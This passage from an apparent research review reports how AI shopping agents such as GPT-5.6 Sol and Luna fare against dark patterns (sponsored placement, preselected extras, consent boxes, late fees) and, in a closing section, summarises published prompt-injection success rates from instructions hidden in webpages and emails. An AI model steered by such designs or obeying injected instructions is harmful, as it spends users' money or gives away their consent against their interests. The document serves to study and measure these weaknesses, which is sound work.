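|---|---|
| Sponsored placement | 36.7 |
| Biased ranking | 25.0 |
| Part of the price shown late | 16.7 |
| Preselected extras and bundles | 10.0 |
| Discounts and old prices | 6.7 |
| Extra steps | 5.0 |
| Badges and prominent ratings | 3.3 |
| Scarcity and popularity | 1.7 |

The last three rows represent three runs, two runs and one run, so they may be due to chance alone. Effects this small fit the earlier evidence that a badge or a low-stock notice has little influence when the request already settles the choice. A product's place on the page still had a large effect. All eight kinds together caused a drop of 48.3 points, not much more than sponsored placement alone.

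A further test shows that sponsored placement affected the agent's choice as well as the product's visibility. The researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results. The number of runs in which the agent opened the product's page rose from 45 out of 60 to all 60, and the number in which it bought the product rose from none to 48. In many of those 48 runs, the agent would have looked at the product without the sponsored placement and rejected it.

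In Kim and colleagues' shelf experiment, by contrast, position mattered much less when only one product met a stated need. The two results may be compatible. A picture of a shelf shows all 12 products at once, whereas an agent in a marketplace must decide when to stop looking, and the marketplace controls what the agent sees first.

The problem was much worse in the largest catalogue, which had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, with filters and sorting available. Sol at high effort bought the best product 90% of the time in the neutral version. With the steering on, it failed in all 50 runs, each time stopping on the first page and buying a product that met the user's requirements but wasn't the best available. The same model at the same effort had succeeded in 90% of runs against the steering when there were only about 70 products. A good score in a small shop may therefore be a poor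 predictor of performance in a large one.

When a request gave two preferences without ranking them, Sol usually bought the product that best met the first preference, out of those it had inspected. It did so in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. Sellers don't control the wording of the request, but a model that infers a priority from word order might also infer one from a prominent label.

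Sol could search properly, though, when it was given a procedure. Li and colleagues wrote a scaffold that made the model list the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool to check, before buying, whether it had searched enough. Sol's success in the large catalogue rose from 0% to 80%. Putting similar advice in the prompt, without the list or the tool, raised its success only to 13.3%. With the same scaffold, the smaller open model Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2%, even though its tasks were easier. For this kind of failure, capability seems to matter partly because it lets a model use a good procedure that someone else supplies.

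No people did these tasks, so we can't tell whether they would do better than Sol's 0%. Few shoppers would read 88 pages of results, but many would probably think to sort them by price.

### Pop-ups avoided, consent boxes missed

GPT-5.6 Luna, a small 2026 model, shows very uneven weaknesses on tests that are closer to ordinary dark patterns. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) proposed a defence for agents and also measured how Luna did without it. One of the tests ran Luna in Browser Use on TrickyArena, a set of four sites by Ersoy and colleagues.

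Luna fell for the trick in 26 of 88 cases (29.5%), compared with Ersoy and colleagues' average of 41% for agents running on GPT-4o. The lower rate comes from counting one easily resisted pop-up many times. Thirty-two of the 88 cases are altered versions of the same pop-up for a premium membership, and Luna fell for only three of them. In the other 56 cases, the tricks worked 23 times, or 41%. The exact match with Ersoy and colleagues' figure is a coincidence, since they averaged over six agents and used a different mixture of tasks.

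Yang and colleagues also ran Luna on WebDecept, a set of 45 shopping tasks that each appear with several kinds of deception. The table combines results from the two tests.

| Design | Trick worked on GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|
| Pop-ups and banners, WebDecept | 3 of 180 |
| Premium membership pop-up in all versions, TrickyArena | 3 of 36 |
| Sponsored products and advertisements, TrickyArena | 0 of 8 |
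| Shaming, TrickyArena | 0 of 6 |
| Donation added to the basket, WebDecept | 37 of 45 |
| Cookie consent, TrickyArena | 4 of 4 |
| Terms of service, TrickyArena | 6 of 6 |
| Complex settings, TrickyArena | 6 of 6 |

Luna almost always dismissed or ignored designs that interrupted it with an offer, but it almost always accepted consent, settings and basket contents that the site had chosen in advance. The division is clear, although some of these numbers are very small.

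A higher completion rate would not have protected the user either. Luna completed 71 of the 88 TrickyArena tasks, and in 18 of those 71 it also did what the dark pattern's designer wanted.

Luna is the smallest GPT-5.6 model, so Sol might do better on these tricks. The marketplace results don't show whether it would. Preselected extras and bundles lowered Sol's score by ten points, but Li and colleagues scored the purchase by whether it satisfied the request, so an agent that bought a suitable laptop could score well even if it also agreed to share the user's data.

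Other experiments give some reason for optimism about larger models. GPT-5 was far more cautious than GPT-5-mini in Shimizu and colleagues' experiment, and Claude Opus was the only model that never bought the fake deal in Manic's test. But both results concern doubts about a product or an offer, and neither involves a pre-ticked box.

The evidence suggests that more capable agents are most likely to improve on weaknesses that careful comparison can fix, such as falling for a fee added late in a purchase, a poor-value promotion or a sponsored product in a short list. They improve less reliably at knowing when to keep searching a long list. There is no good evidence yet that they better handle consent and other choices that a site preselects.

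### Progress against prompt injection

Model developers publish more about resistance to prompt injection, and they report progress. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.8 across its safety tests for agents and improved most at resisting prompt injection, including during browser use.

Larger models aren't always harder to manipulate. In OpenAI's tests, instructions hidden in webpages, emails and other material succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These differences are small, but they run in the opposite direction from the marketplace results, where Sol did far better than the smaller models.

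Resisting injected commands and choosing well in a shop designed to steer buyers seem to be separate abilities, since a pre-ticked box or a sponsored listing contains no command to distrust. A low success rate for injection attacks is good for users, but it is weak evidence that an agent can resist dark patterns.

### How long does a comparison with people last?

The three experiments that gave people and agents the same manipulative pages used no model newer than GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On Li and colleagues' retail site, GPT-5 at low effort never bought the best product when the steering was on. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol bought it in about half of its runs at the same setting. Most of that improvement came in the eleven weeks between the versions of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that the researchers tested. A gap between how agents and people choose products could therefore shrink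 a lot before researchers publish it.

Findings about extras slipped into the basket may hold true for longer. GPT-5 fell for most of Cuvin and colleagues' sneaking tricks, and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna still left the donation in most of its baskets. The tests and model sizes differ, but these results don't suggest rapid progress.

None of the dark-pattern tests here includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Extending the 2026 trend to them would be risky, because Sol's results changed from 90% to 0% when only the size of the shop changed. Rerunning Cuvin and colleagues' tasks with these models would be more informative, and researchers could probably reuse the existing human scores for comparison. They would also need to report how many runs ended with neither outcome, so that readers could tell an agent that resisted a trick from one that never reached it.
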